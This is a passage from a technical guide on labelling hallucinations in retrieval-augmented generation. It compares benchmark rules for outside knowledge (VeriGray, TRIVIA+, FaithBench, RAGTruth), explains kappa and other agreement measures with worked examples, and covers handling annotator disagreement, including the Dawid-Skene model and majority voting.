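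Missing values cause a related problem. The business data in RAGTruth has fields such as outdoor seating, and some contain "null", which means that the value is unknown. Models often read "null" as "no" and wrote that the business lacked the feature. Niu and colleagues label such statements baseless, which is right, because a missing value doesn't show that the feature is absent. This rule accounts for 209 of the 354 hallucinations they marked in GPT-4's business descriptions, so reading "null" as "no" would have cut the count by more than half.

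### Facts the reader supplies

The hardest neutral claims follow from the context only if the reader adds outside knowledge. In the main example from Ding and colleagues, a golf article reports that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. A summary says that he has won the Masters Tournament six times.

A golf fan would understand Nicklaus's green jackets to mean that he won the Masters, because the winner receives one. Someone who has never followed golf would learn only that he had received green jackets. The "generic hearer" in the AIS guidelines doesn't help here, because the guidelines don't specify whether that hearer follows golf.

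VeriGray separates such cases from inventions with the classes Out-Dependent and Fabricated, introduced earlier. In symbols, for a sentence *s* and with *E* for outside knowledge:

- *s* is Out-Dependent if *D* ⊭ *s* but *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ *s*;
- *s* is Fabricated if *D* ⊭ *s*, *D* ⊭ ¬*s* and *D* ∪ *E* ⊭ *s*.

In the golf example, *D* includes the six jackets, and *E* includes the fact that players win a green jacket at the Masters. The sentence is Out-Dependent because both facts are needed to show that Nicklaus won the Masters six times.

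Because *E* leaves out knowledge of language, the border between knowledge of language and other knowledge matters, but it isn't sharp. For example, golf writers use "green jacket" almost as another name for the Masters title, so one could argue that the link is a matter of vocabulary and that the document supports the sentence.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in which the label depends on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. They found that 159 of 1,749 items (9.1%) from 14 fact-checking benchmarks were ambiguous, and attributed the ambiguity in a fifth of these mainly to knowledge that the document lacked. This is probably an undercount, because they inspected only the 344 items on which models had given plausible reasons for disagreeing with the human label, and they counted a missing full name as a different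 kind of ambiguity.

Suppose the summary had said that Nicklaus never won the Masters. *D* and *E* together refute this, but *D* alone does not, so under these definitions the sentence is Fabricated rather than Contradicting. The Fabricated class therefore mixes sentences known to be false with sentences that nobody can check. A team that wants to separate them needs another class, for sentences where *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ ¬*s* but *D* ⊭ ¬*s*. Read literally, the definitions would also make many ordinary contradictions Fabricated, since even the conflict over Mozart's birthplace depends on knowing that a person can be born in only one place.

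It also follows that a sentence can be Out-Dependent even if the document contributes nothing to it. The Gettysburg casualty figure belongs to the class if a reliable page confirms it, even though the passage gives no figure. The reader supplies the claim itself in that case, whereas in the green jacket example the reader only adds a general fact about golf to the document's facts about Nicklaus.

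Annotators can tell these apart by writing down the outside fact they used and asking whether it would establish the claim without the document. If it would, the model has added information; otherwise, the fact only helps the reader interpret the document. A lenient team could reasonably accept the Masters sentence but reject the casualty figure.

Ding and colleagues also assume that the document, *D*, and outside knowledge, *E*, never conflict. If a document is wrong about the world, *D* and *E* together are inconsistent and formally entail everything, so every sentence the document leaves open would be Out-Dependent. Annotators therefore have to exclude from *E* anything that conflicts with the document.

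### How common such sentences are

To build VeriGray, Ding and colleagues took documents and summaries from FaithBench and discarded the original labels. They dropped documents less than twice as long as their summaries and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. This gave them 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences.

The two annotators were graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI. They trained on standard examples and passed a quiz on hard cases. When a document didn't support a sentence, they searched the web. They could choose the label Out-Dependent only if they cited a reliable page, such as a Wikipedia article. The team saved these pages with the dataset.

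About 12% of the sentences were Fabricated, about 9% were Out-Dependent, and under 1% were Ambiguous. The Out-Dependent sentences, which a web page could confirm, therefore made up more than 40% of the neutral ones.

The choice of rule therefore has a large effect on a model's score. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were Fabricated or Contradicting, and another 16% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, so its error rate is about 6% if outside knowledge is acceptable and about 22% if it isn't. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, 32% of sentences were Fabricated or Contradicting.

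To label a sentence Out-Dependent, an annotator needs a web page that supports it, and one good page is enough. "Fabricated" is correct only if neither the document nor anything else the annotator could have found supports the sentence. A true detail is therefore labelled Fabricated if no page reports it or if the annotator doesn't search carefully enough, so the 9% is more likely to be too low than too high.

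Ding and colleagues also used five language models to look for errors in the labels, but they excluded sentences labelled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, where a further check would have been most useful. These classes are also difficult for automatic checkers (see the section on models as labellers).

*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), which tests answers about places, similarly divides claims by whether they come from the supplied brief and whether they are correct. Correct or defensible outside knowledge counts as "recall", and false or unverifiable outside content counts as "hallucination". In one example, the answer gives a number of stations although the brief doesn't mention public transport. This counts as hallucination because nothing supports the number, whereas a correct number would have counted as recall.

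### Looking up terms but not facts

Chen and colleagues don't use a separate class. Instead, they limit what TRIVIA+ annotators may look up:

- If the question directly asks for the information, annotators may not use the internet to assess the answer.
- If the claim is about general terms and concepts, they may read about them to understand the claim better.
- If the claim is about specific events, dates or people, they may not use the internet and must choose Not Mentioned.

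In one example, an answer about the film *Toy Story 5* reports that "Pete Docter, the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar" said the sequel could surprise audiences. The source article attributes the remark to Docter but doesn't mention his job. The expected label is Not Mentioned, even though his job title is easy to find online.

This result is harsh for a sentence whose main point is correct, but it comes mostly from labelling whole sentences. If an extractor had split the sentence into separate claims, the claim about the sequel would be entailed and only the job title would be neutral.

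Under this rule, annotators don't have to search the web for every unsupported name and date, and they can't excuse a model's additions just because they happen to know them. But the word "general" is open to interpretation. An annotator might treat "green jacket" as a golf term and look it up, or treat the Masters wins as specific events and refuse to. Looking it up seems closer to the spirit of the rule, because the annotator is checking what the phrase means, and the facts about Nicklaus must still come from the document.

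### The "benign" label in FaithBench

Bao and colleagues argue that some hallucinations are welcome, because users often value the knowledge a model adds. FaithBench, their collection of summaries by ten models, therefore has three labels for text that isn't clearly consistent with the passage:

- **Benign** text is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it, so that a reader accepts or even welcomes it.
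- **Questionable** text may or may not be a hallucination, depending on who judges it.
- **Unwanted** text is clearly a hallucination and not benign. It either contradicts the passage or is unsupported, impossible to infer and not factual.

One benign example is a summary that has "Joe Biden" where the passage has "President Biden". Few people would want to count that as an error, though a strict annotator would have to.

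The original dataset has 660 summaries, ten for each of 66 passages. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a version with 75 passages. Bao and colleagues picked passages on which automatic detectors often disagreed, so hallucination rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary text. The table has four of the ten models, all now old. Each column gives the share of summaries with at least one hallucination of the kinds counted in that column.

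| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and Questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
| Command R | 74% | 84% | 93% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of the ten models if only unwanted text counts, but joint seventh if benign text counts too. Small gaps between models mean little with so few summaries per model. Still, a model that adds a lot of background can rank well or badly depending on whether a team counts benign additions.

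The definition of "benign" is difficult to apply because it combines what supports an addition with whether a reader likes it. In one example from the guidelines, the passage reads "I ate a lot for lunch" and the output reads "Overeating causes obesity." The output may be true, but readers are unlikely to want it in a summary. The definition also covers text supported by reasoning, but if that reasoning starts from the passage alone, the text is entailed (what Ding and colleagues call implicit support) and isn't a hallucination.

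Two more of the published examples are hard to reconcile. In the first, a passage describes who directed and wrote *Finding Dory*, and a summary calls it a film. Bao and colleagues label this addition Benign because general knowledge confirms it. In the second, a passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries as of 22 February 2020, and a summary calls them cases of "the disease". They label this addition Unwanted because a reader can't infer it with certainty. But most readers would recognise these as early COVID-19 figures, so world knowledge supports this addition just as well.

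The extra labels seem hard to use, judging by the annotators' agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries were counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when Questionable became a third category. All three figures are from after the annotators discussed their disagreements. Before that, alpha was as low as 0 in places.

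Ding and colleagues call the definitions of Benign and Questionable subjective and hard to apply consistently. They relabelled several FaithBench sentences to make the point:

| Summary and passage | FaithBench annotators | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The summary dates a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014. The passage says only that it is the prize's 46th year. | All chose Consistent | Out-Dependent |
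| The summary calls a July 2013 explosion the last one at a plant. The passage calls it "another explosion". | Two of three chose Questionable | Out-Dependent |
| The summary says golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record with two holes-in-one. The record was for all five made that day. | One of four chose Benign, two Questionable | Fabricated |
| The summary says Turkey claims a jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace. The passage has "its airspace". | All chose Unwanted | Ambiguous |

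The Booker Prize example is the most persuasive. The year is such an ordinary detail that every annotator failed to notice it isn't in the passage. The golf example is also a fair criticism, because one annotator had excused a misreading as a harmless addition.

The new label for the Turkish claim is less convincing. "Its airspace" most naturally means Turkey's, and on that reading the summary is wrong, as FaithBench's annotators decided. The explosion claim is Out-Dependent only if a search confirms that no other explosion happened between that one and the events in the article. Needing outside knowledge to check the claim isn't enough for that label. Ding and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate errors, so they don't show how common such errors are in FaithBench.

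Requiring a web page that supports an addition gives annotators a clearer test than asking them what a reader would welcome. But the page can only show that the addition is true, not whether it belongs in the summary.

### Choosing a rule

The next table applies each rule to two of the examples.

| Rule | Used in | Nicklaus has won the Masters six times | Docter is Pixar's chief creative officer |
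|---|---|---|---|
| Allow no outside knowledge | ragR, RAGTruth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Allow annotators to look up general terms | TRIVIA+ | Entailed if "green jacket" is a general term, otherwise neutral | Neutral |
| Excuse acceptable additions | FaithBench | Benign | Benign |
| Give outside knowledge its own class | VeriGray | Out-Dependent | Out-Dependent |

The strictest rule, and the simplest to state, allows no outside knowledge. In ragR, Rehman and colleagues have annotators judge generated answers by the supplied context alone. For statements in reference answers, the instructions count anything that requires outside knowledge or speculation as unsupported. No annotator can follow such a rule literally, since even ordinary paraphrases depend on some shared knowledge of the world. In practice, the rule means that annotators add only what any reader can be assumed to know.

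Niu and colleagues give a good reason for being strict. Language models often get detailed facts wrong when they rely on memory, partly because their knowledge may be out of date, and RAG systems usually instruct them not to add unsupported facts. An unsupported addition breaks that instruction even if it is true, and other additions may be false.

This reason is strongest when the claim is about a particular patient. In an example from Chung and colleagues, a summary says that a man was intubated because of worsening septic shock. A clinician would find this plausible, but according to the notes he was intubated for a procedure. Medical knowledge makes this sort of error harder to notice. Annotators checking claims against medical records should be free to look up a term such as "COPD", but should never use general knowledge to fill in what happened to the patient.

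Legal AI systems need a similar rule. A model may accurately reproduce a legal principle that comes from another jurisdiction, or from a case that a later court overruled. A lawyer also needs a source to cite. The safest approach is to let annotators look up legal terms, but have them label as neutral any rule, date or holding that isn't in the documents, however familiar it is.

But not all medical writing calls for strictness. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) studied 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews, written by the reviews' authors. Experts classed 44% of the 2,740 sentences as explanations that added material such as definitions or background to the abstract. About two-thirds of these could not be verified directly against the abstract. Under the strictest rule, roughly 29% of the sentences in the summaries would therefore be neutral and count as hallucinations. The figure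 is approximate, because the summaries were the most readable in a larger collection and annotators agreed only moderately on which sentences were explanations (kappa 0.43).

A team can't accept all such explanations, though. *FactPICO* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama-2 wrote simpler summaries of medical trials than an earlier model, Alpaca, but added more false information.

You and Guo's method, designed for automatic checking, compares explanations with medical textbooks and a clinical reference as well as the abstract. Human annotators can do the same. This in effect replaces the open-ended *E* with a fixed set of approved sources added to the context. An explanation of what a bronchodilator does can then be entailed, while an unsupported claim about the trial's results stays neutral. Annotators no longer have to decide what counts as common knowledge, but someone has to choose the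 sources and keep them current.

For general summaries, such as a news digest, a separate class for outside knowledge usually works best. Readers lose little if a summary adds a president's first name or explains what a green jacket signifies, and a strict score would push developers to remove such helpful background. Labelling these additions "entailed" would hide how much of the summary came from the model's memory. With a separate class, the team can report the share of outside knowledge separately and decide later whether to count it as an error.

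The drawback is having to search the web for every claim that the context leaves open. A team that can't do this could flag additions that look true, as RAGTruth does, and look up a random sample of flagged and unflagged additions to see how often the annotators guessed right.

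## Measuring and handling disagreement between annotators

Two careful annotators who follow the same guidelines will still label some claims differently. A team should measure how often this happens and which labels it affects before deciding how to handle it.

Suppose two annotators independently label the same 100 claims. In the table, the rows are the first annotator's labels and the columns are the second's.

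| | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entailed** | 70 | 6 | 0 | 76 |
| **Neutral** | 4 | 12 | 2 | 18 |
| **Contradicted** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | 74 | 21 | 5 | 100 |

They chose the same label for 70 + 12 + 3 claims, so their raw agreement is 85%. That figure is flattering. Most of the claims are entailed, and two people who ignored the texts and picked labels at random in these proportions would also agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa discounts this chance agreement:

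$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. The totals give a *p*<sub>e</sub> of 0.76 × 0.74 + 0.18 × 0.21 + 0.06 × 0.05, or about 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), which is 0.62 using the unrounded *p*<sub>e</sub>. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

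Merging neutral with contradicted raises raw agreement to 90% and kappa to 0.73. This doesn't make the annotators more reliable, because it only hides their five disagreements between neutral and contradicted. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), on a hallucination-detection competition, reports a similar pattern in real data. Kappa was 0.92 when annotators decided only whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 when they also chose a broad type of hallucination, and 0.80 for narrower types.

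### Agreement on rare labels

Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows which labels cause trouble. To find out, take the number of claims that both annotators gave a label, double it, and divide by the total number of times the two of them used that label:

- entailed: 2 × 70 / (76 + 74) = 0.93;
- neutral: 2 × 12 / (18 + 21) = 0.62;
- contradicted: 2 × 3 / (6 + 5) = 0.55.

The overall 85% agreement mostly reflects the entailed claims. Of the eight claims that at least one annotator labelled contradicted, the annotators agreed on only three, so a study of contradictions would have very few agreed labels to rely on.

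Figures for rare labels are also unstable. If the second annotator had called one of those three claims neutral, raw agreement would have fallen only from 85% to 84%, but agreement on "contradicted" would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.40. Even the overall kappa is uncertain with 100 claims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.80 by the usual approximation. A team that cares about contradictions should have two people label extra claims that are likely to be contradicted, and report those results separately from the random sample.

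The table also shows where the guidelines need work. Ten of the fifteen disputes are between entailed and neutral, five between neutral and contradicted, and none between entailed and contradicted. More training on overstatements and outside knowledge would probably help annotators more than further examples of contradiction.

### Comparing published figures

Published agreement figures look easy to compare, but they come from different tasks.

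| Dataset | What annotators judged | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Claim-triplets, three labels | 95.0% raw |
| RAGTruth | Whole responses, hallucinated or not | 91.8% raw |
| Halluscoring | Whole answers, hallucinated or not | Cohen's kappa 0.92 |
| Valjakka and colleagues' questions | Whole answers, factually correct or not | Cohen's kappa 0.81 |
| TRIVIA+ | Sentences, four labels | Fleiss' kappa 0.46 |

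RefChecker's 95% agreement is not corrected for chance and comes from the 23% of triplets that two people labelled. If those triplets had roughly the same mix of labels as the whole benchmark (about 60% entailed, 25% neutral and 15% contradicted), kappa would be about 0.9. The conditions also favoured agreement, because Hu and colleagues trained six experts in language processing as annotators, gave them very short claims to judge, and let them discard a badly extracted triplet instead of labelling it.

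TRIVIA+ was much harder to label. Chen and colleagues used much longer contexts and picked answers that shared few words with the reference answers, because those were more likely to contain hallucinations. They measured agreement on cases with three independent votes, using Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two annotators. Their low agreement figure doesn't show that their annotators were less careful than RefChecker's.

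Valjakka and colleagues asked whether an answer was factually correct. Two people labelled 300 of the 900 answers, and the confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.73 to 0.88. Because the question was different, this result is only weak evidence of how well people would agree on whether a long document entails a claim.

The mix of labels also affects kappa. In *Enhancing LLM Factual Accuracy with RAG to Counter Hallucinations* (2024), two annotators agreed on 83.3% of items and had a kappa of 0.67. Their kappa was higher than in the example of 100 claims, despite lower raw agreement, because chance agreement must have been around 50% rather than 60%.

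### When almost every answer is faithful

The effect is extreme when nearly every item gets the same label. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) studied a RAG system that answers questions from the Danish national encyclopedia. Three annotators scored 100 answers for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.78, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01, which is no better than chance. The same annotators reached an alpha of 0.50 for the relevance of the answers and 0.60 for the quality of the retrieved documents, where scores varied more.

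Hussain and Nielbo attribute the low alpha to scores bunched near the top of the scale, not to real disagreement. They are right that this leaves alpha little variation to measure, but they overstate the effect when they write that even perfectly consistent annotators would end up near 0. Annotators who gave the same few low scores to the same answers would have an alpha of 1. A value near 0 means that these three annotators hardly agreed on which answers deserved less than full marks.

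A simpler case shows why. Suppose each of two annotators flags 5 of 100 claims as unfaithful.

| Claims flagged by both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.58 |
| 0 | 90% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the annotators agree on 90% of the claims but on none of the hallucinations. A reader needs both the raw agreement and the kappa. The high raw agreement supports the conclusion that most claims are faithful, but the kappa is a reason not to use the labels to pick out the unfaithful ones or to test a checker meant to find them.

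### Agreeing on the wrong label

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either, because two annotators can overlook the same mistake. RAGTruth, in which Niu and colleagues had annotators mark each hallucinated span of text, is an example. In one case, the source says the best 3D ultrasound pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks of pregnancy. The response recommends "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", so the annotators marked those words as an evident conflict.

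Two people labelled each of the 17,790 responses, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on spans. Spans are harder to agree on because two people can notice the same mistake but mark different words. In the ultrasound case, one person might mark only "20 and 32" and the other the whole phrase.

About 43% of the responses contained a hallucination. If each annotator flagged roughly that share, 91.8% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.83, which most researchers would consider strong.

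A later re-annotation nevertheless found many more hallucinations. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) introduces RAGTruth-Enhance, which has new labels for 2,675 of the responses. The labels changed in 1,546 of them, and 676 of those had no marked hallucination before. The new version has 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original. It adds 3,540 spans:

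| Kind of hallucination | Spans added | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | 38.6% |
| Error in numbers or logic | 900 | 25.4% |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.5% |
| Details from the model's own knowledge | 286 | 8.1% |
| Other | 366 | 10.3% |

Some of these are plain oversights. One source reports that an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response changes this to "100 passengers and 5 crew". The original annotators missed the error, probably because both numbers appear in the source.

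But more than half of the new spans are generalisations or inferences, where the label depends on how strict the annotator is, so part of the increase may come from a stricter standard. The original hallucination rate is probably too low, though how far depends on whose standard the reader accepts.

### Mistakes and differences of reading

When two annotators disagree, one of them may have missed a sentence or misread a number. That annotator will usually change the label when someone points out the evidence. Other disagreements remain because both annotators have seen the same evidence and can defend their labels. More training won't remove these disagreements, and a rule that forces one answer only hides them.

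In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found that disagreement over natural language inference (NLI) labels often persisted when they collected more ratings or gave raters more context. If carelessness had caused most of the disagreement, the extra ratings should have made one answer stand out.

A handful of votes is too few to measure how divided readers are. If readers in general are evenly split between two labels, five annotators will still divide 5–0 or 4–1 more than a third of the time, which looks like a clear majority. ChaosNLI's 100 votes per pair are enough to distinguish an even split from a few stray votes, but collecting that many is far too expensive for most projects. Even with 100 votes, you can't tell whether the minority was careless or noticed something everyone else missed.

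Asking annotators to explain their labels helps separate mistakes from real disagreement better than collecting more labels does. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators relabel 500 MultiNLI pairs and explain each label. The annotators then judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label. This produced 1,933 explanations and 7,732 judgments. A label that its own annotator no longer defends is probably a mistake, but if annotators still defend two different labels for the same pair, that suggests they interpret it differently. A small team can use the same method on only the claims it disagrees about.

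### Claims that leave something out

The AmbiFC dataset has many claims that people can reasonably read in more than one way. Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (*AMBIFC*, 2024) took yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine, had crowd workers turn them into statements, and paired the statements with passages from Wikipedia. Annotators gave each passage two labels, then three more if either of the first two was "supporting" or "refuting". The dataset contains 51,369 claim-passage pairs, covering 10,722 claims.

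| Claim | Evidence | Votes | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| You cannot have a skunk as a pet. | Keeping a skunk is legal in Britain. | 5 refuted, 1 neutral, 1 supported | The claim names no country. |
| Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK. | They match British coins in size, weight and metal, and sometimes circulate in Britain. | 4 neutral, 2 refuted, 1 supported | "Can" may mean "are able to" or "are legally allowed to". |
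| It is rare to have 6 wisdom teeth. | Most adults have four, but some have more. | 3 supported, 2 neutral | Readers differ on how likely an inference has to be. |
| Steve Carell will appear in season 9 of *The Office*. | He returned for a cameo in the series finale. | 5 supported, 2 refuted | The passage doesn't say whether the finale was in season 9. |

The skunk claim is underspecified, meaning it leaves out a detail that the label depends on. The evidence from Britain contradicts it as a general statement, but if the person who asked had a particular American state in mind, that evidence is irrelevant and the claim is neutral.

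Annotators often knew when a case was doubtful. They could mark a supporting or refuting label as uncertain, or a neutral passage as relevant. Among passages with at least five votes, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55 when no annotator had used either mark and 0.21 when at least one had. Asking annotators to mark doubtful labels takes almost no extra effort and helps a team decide which passages to review first.

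Annotators who reached different verdicts also tended to rely on different sentences. For passages where at least two annotators had reached the same verdict, Glockner and colleagues found that alpha for the choice of evidence sentences was 0.26 among all the annotators of a passage, but 0.57 among those who agreed on the verdict. When two annotators disagree, comparing the sentences they marked is therefore a good first step.

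To find out what causes disagreement, the team classified 384 examples by the kind of inference they required. Disagreement was most strongly associated with vague words, underspecified claims and inferences about what is merely likely. These and the other factors in the analysis, such as text length, explained 37% of the variation. One linguist classified nearly all the examples, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

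Mistakes also caused some of the disagreement. Annotators agreed less on claims that contained a negation, which Glockner and colleagues attribute to confusion. But when the researchers reviewed about 12,500 completed tasks, they had to correct only 3.2% for breaking the guidelines, too few to explain so much disagreement.

In RAG, a model writes its claims from the context, so underspecified claims should be rarer than in AmbiFC, but splitting a response into claims can create them. If the refund claim in the earlier example loses its 30-day condition, annotators may disagree about whether it applies to all customers or only some. They should return to the original response and restore the condition before arguing about the label.

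Other disputes arise because the guidelines lack a rule on, for example, how much outside knowledge to allow or when to assume that two texts describe the same event. If the same missing rule causes several disputes, the team should write it and relabel every claim it affects, including those on which the annotators happened to agree.

### Finding bad labels in existing benchmarks

In the study of ambiguous benchmark items mentioned earlier, Seo and colleagues also looked for wrong labels. They did this without rereading all 1,749 items:

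1. Four language models judged each item and gave their reasons. The team set aside the 40% of items where at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Automatic judges checked whether the reasons covered the whole statement, matched the verdict and made sense at each step. Only 344 items passed all three checks.
3. Two of the authors then reviewed each of these items, at about four minutes apiece. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was open to debate.

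The two reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the items at first, so the team rechecked the disagreements that a simple mistake might explain. The final count was 117 mislabelled items, 159 ambiguous ones, and 68 where the original label was right and the model was wrong.

| Cause of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or indirect information in the document | 37.7% | The document has only a surname and the statement has a full name. |
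| Wording with more than one meaning | 29.6% | A key term changes its meaning with the context. |
| Knowledge that the document lacks | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water. |
| Rounding and precision | 10.1% | The document has 1,000.3 and the statement has 1,000. |
| Other | 2.5% | – |

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items changed how the models ranked. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims, fell from second of nine to fifth, behind o1 and two open reasoning models. Its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4. Leaving the ambiguous items in had helped MiniCheck, because it matched the original labels best on those items, scoring 30.9 against 9.4 for o1.

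However, the method is biased. Reviewers saw an item only if a large language model had disagreed with its label and given plausible reasons, so they never saw wrong labels that matched all four models' answers. Every correction also moved a label towards a model's answer. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the comparison, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may answer in similar ways. The new ranking is probably better than the old one, but it may favour large models a little.

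RAGTruth's labels look much more reliable here than in RAGTruth-Enhance. Seo and colleagues judged seven of the 100 RAGTruth items in the sample ambiguous. The remaining counts suggest few corrections, although changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The two results are compatible because Seo and colleagues checked single statements that a model had flagged as doubtful, whereas RAGTruth-Enhance counts a long response as changed even if only one span was added.

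### A working procedure

Chen and colleagues describe how they labelled TRIVIA+ in enough detail for another team to copy:

1. Train the annotators. Their 18 annotators, all fluent in English, had two rounds of training, and the researchers checked their work and gave feedback on repeated errors.
2. Have two people label each sentence independently.
3. If they disagree, collect two more votes, and accept a label that has three of the four.
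4. If there is still no clear majority, collect another two votes, for a total of six.
5. Use the votes to identify weak annotators and remove them.
6. Collect three votes for every remaining sentence and take the majority.

They used steps 2 to 4 for the first third of the data and step 6 for the rest. Adding votes only after a disagreement saves effort. In the example of 100 claims, two votes each plus another 30 to 60 for the 15 disputed claims would total 230 to 260 votes, compared with 300 for a flat three votes per claim.

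This saving leaves some errors uncorrected, because nobody rechecks a claim when the first two annotators agree. In TRIVIA+, about 11% of the labels that two annotators agreed on were wrong.

That is slightly worse than expected if annotators made mistakes independently. For a yes-or-no label, two independent annotators who were each right 77% of the time, as in TRIVIA+, would be right about 92% of the time when they agreed. With four labels the figure should be higher, since two wrong answers would match less often. The annotators therefore seem to have found some of the same sentences difficult. A cheap safeguard is to collect a third vote for a random sample of the claims on which the first two agreed.

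AmbiFC also warns against stopping at two votes. Glockner and colleagues drew two votes at random from each passage with at least five, and estimated how often two neutral votes would wrongly suggest that everyone had voted neutral. The risk was 0.9% across the dataset but up to 20.9% among passages that annotators had marked as doubtful. A doubtful claim should get more votes even if the first two match.

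TRIVIA+'s rule for ties, described earlier, applies when a single annotator finds several labels equally suitable. It doesn't cover a split among annotators, such as three votes for Supported and three for Not Mentioned. A team should decide in advance how to handle such splits. Applying the same strict rule to them would raise the measured hallucination rate, so it is better to send the sentence to a reviewer or label it ambiguous.

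### Removing weak annotators

To find the weak annotators, Chen and colleagues used a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together, without an answer key:

1. Start with the share of votes for each label as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each annotator's votes with the provisional answers to estimate how often that person confuses one label with another.
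3. Recalculate the probability of each label for each claim, giving more weight to votes that have proved reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Let *p*<sub>k</sub> be the share of claims whose true label is *k*, and let π<sub>kl</sub><sup>(j)</sup> be the probability that annotator *j* chooses label *l* when the true label is *k*. If annotator *j* gave claim *i* the label *l*<sub>ij</sub>, the probability that its true label *T*<sub>i</sub> is *k* is

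$$P(T_i = k \mid \text{votes}) \propto p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k\,l_{ij}}$$

where the product covers everyone who labelled the claim.

Suppose that 75% of claims are entailed and 25% are neutral, with no contradictions. Ana labels both kinds correctly 95% of the time. Ben and Carla are lenient. They recognise 98% of entailed claims but call 60% of neutral claims entailed. Ana labels a claim neutral, and the other two label it entailed. The model compares two products:

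- entailed: 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.036;
- neutral: 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.086.

The probability that the claim is neutral is 0.086 / (0.036 + 0.086), or about 70%, although most votes were for entailed. Ben's and Carla's votes carry little weight because they often label neutral claims as entailed.

The basic model assumes that each claim has one true label, that annotators make mistakes independently, and that claims with the same true label are equally hard. None of these assumptions quite holds for long documents. If most annotators overlook a passage near the end of an article, the model will rate the careful reader who found it as unreliable. It will also underrate someone who consistently takes a valid minority reading. Before removing an annotator, a team should read a sample of that person's disputed labels along with the evidence they marked.

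*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) filters annotators more simply, by calculating kappa for every pair. The researchers kept seven of ten annotators for relevance and six for correctness. This left some answers without an annotator, so they relabelled 21 of 300 for relevance and 38 of 300 for correctness.

This method has the same weakness, since a careful annotator in a careless group has a low kappa with everyone else. Dropping the annotators who disagree most also raises agreement almost automatically, so a team that does this should report the original group's agreement as well.

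### Settling split votes

After annotators vote, a team can use the majority label, ask someone to adjudicate, or keep the full distribution of votes. The table shows the result of each method for the skunk claim, which received five votes for refuted, one for neutral and one for supported.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Contradicted |
| Adjudication | Contradicted if the reviewer reads the claim as general, neutral if the question was about another country |
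| Whole distribution | 71% contradicted, 14% neutral, 14% entailed |

A majority vote takes little effort and needs no further judgment, and it can work well even when individual annotators often disagree. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), five outside annotators judged each response. Krippendorff's alpha for hallucinations was only 0.60, but the majority matched the researchers' labels 90% of the time. Because the researchers had designed the task, this agreement shows that the annotators understood the task as intended, not that the labels were right.

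A majority vote hides the difference between a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split. A single label per passage matches 93.4% of the votes in the part of AmbiFC's test set that annotators considered clear, but only 66.9% in the doubtful part, where it discards about a third of the votes.

Adjudication is good at removing mistakes, because the reviewer can go back to the source text and see what each annotator missed. *Halluscoring 2026* returned unclear or disputed items to an expert in the subject. That makes sense for a medical or legal claim, which two generalists may both get wrong. But when a claim has two valid readings, adjudication just replaces several people's judgment with one person's.

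Keeping the distribution preserves that information and can also help train a checker. A model that Glockner and colleagues trained on full distributions scored 0.83 on a measure where 1 means a perfect match with the distribution of human votes, while one trained on single labels scored 0.77. Some advantage is expected, since only the first model was trained to reproduce the votes. But estimating a distribution takes many votes. With five votes and an evenly divided population, the measured share for a label will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. The method also gives careless votes the same weight as considered ones.

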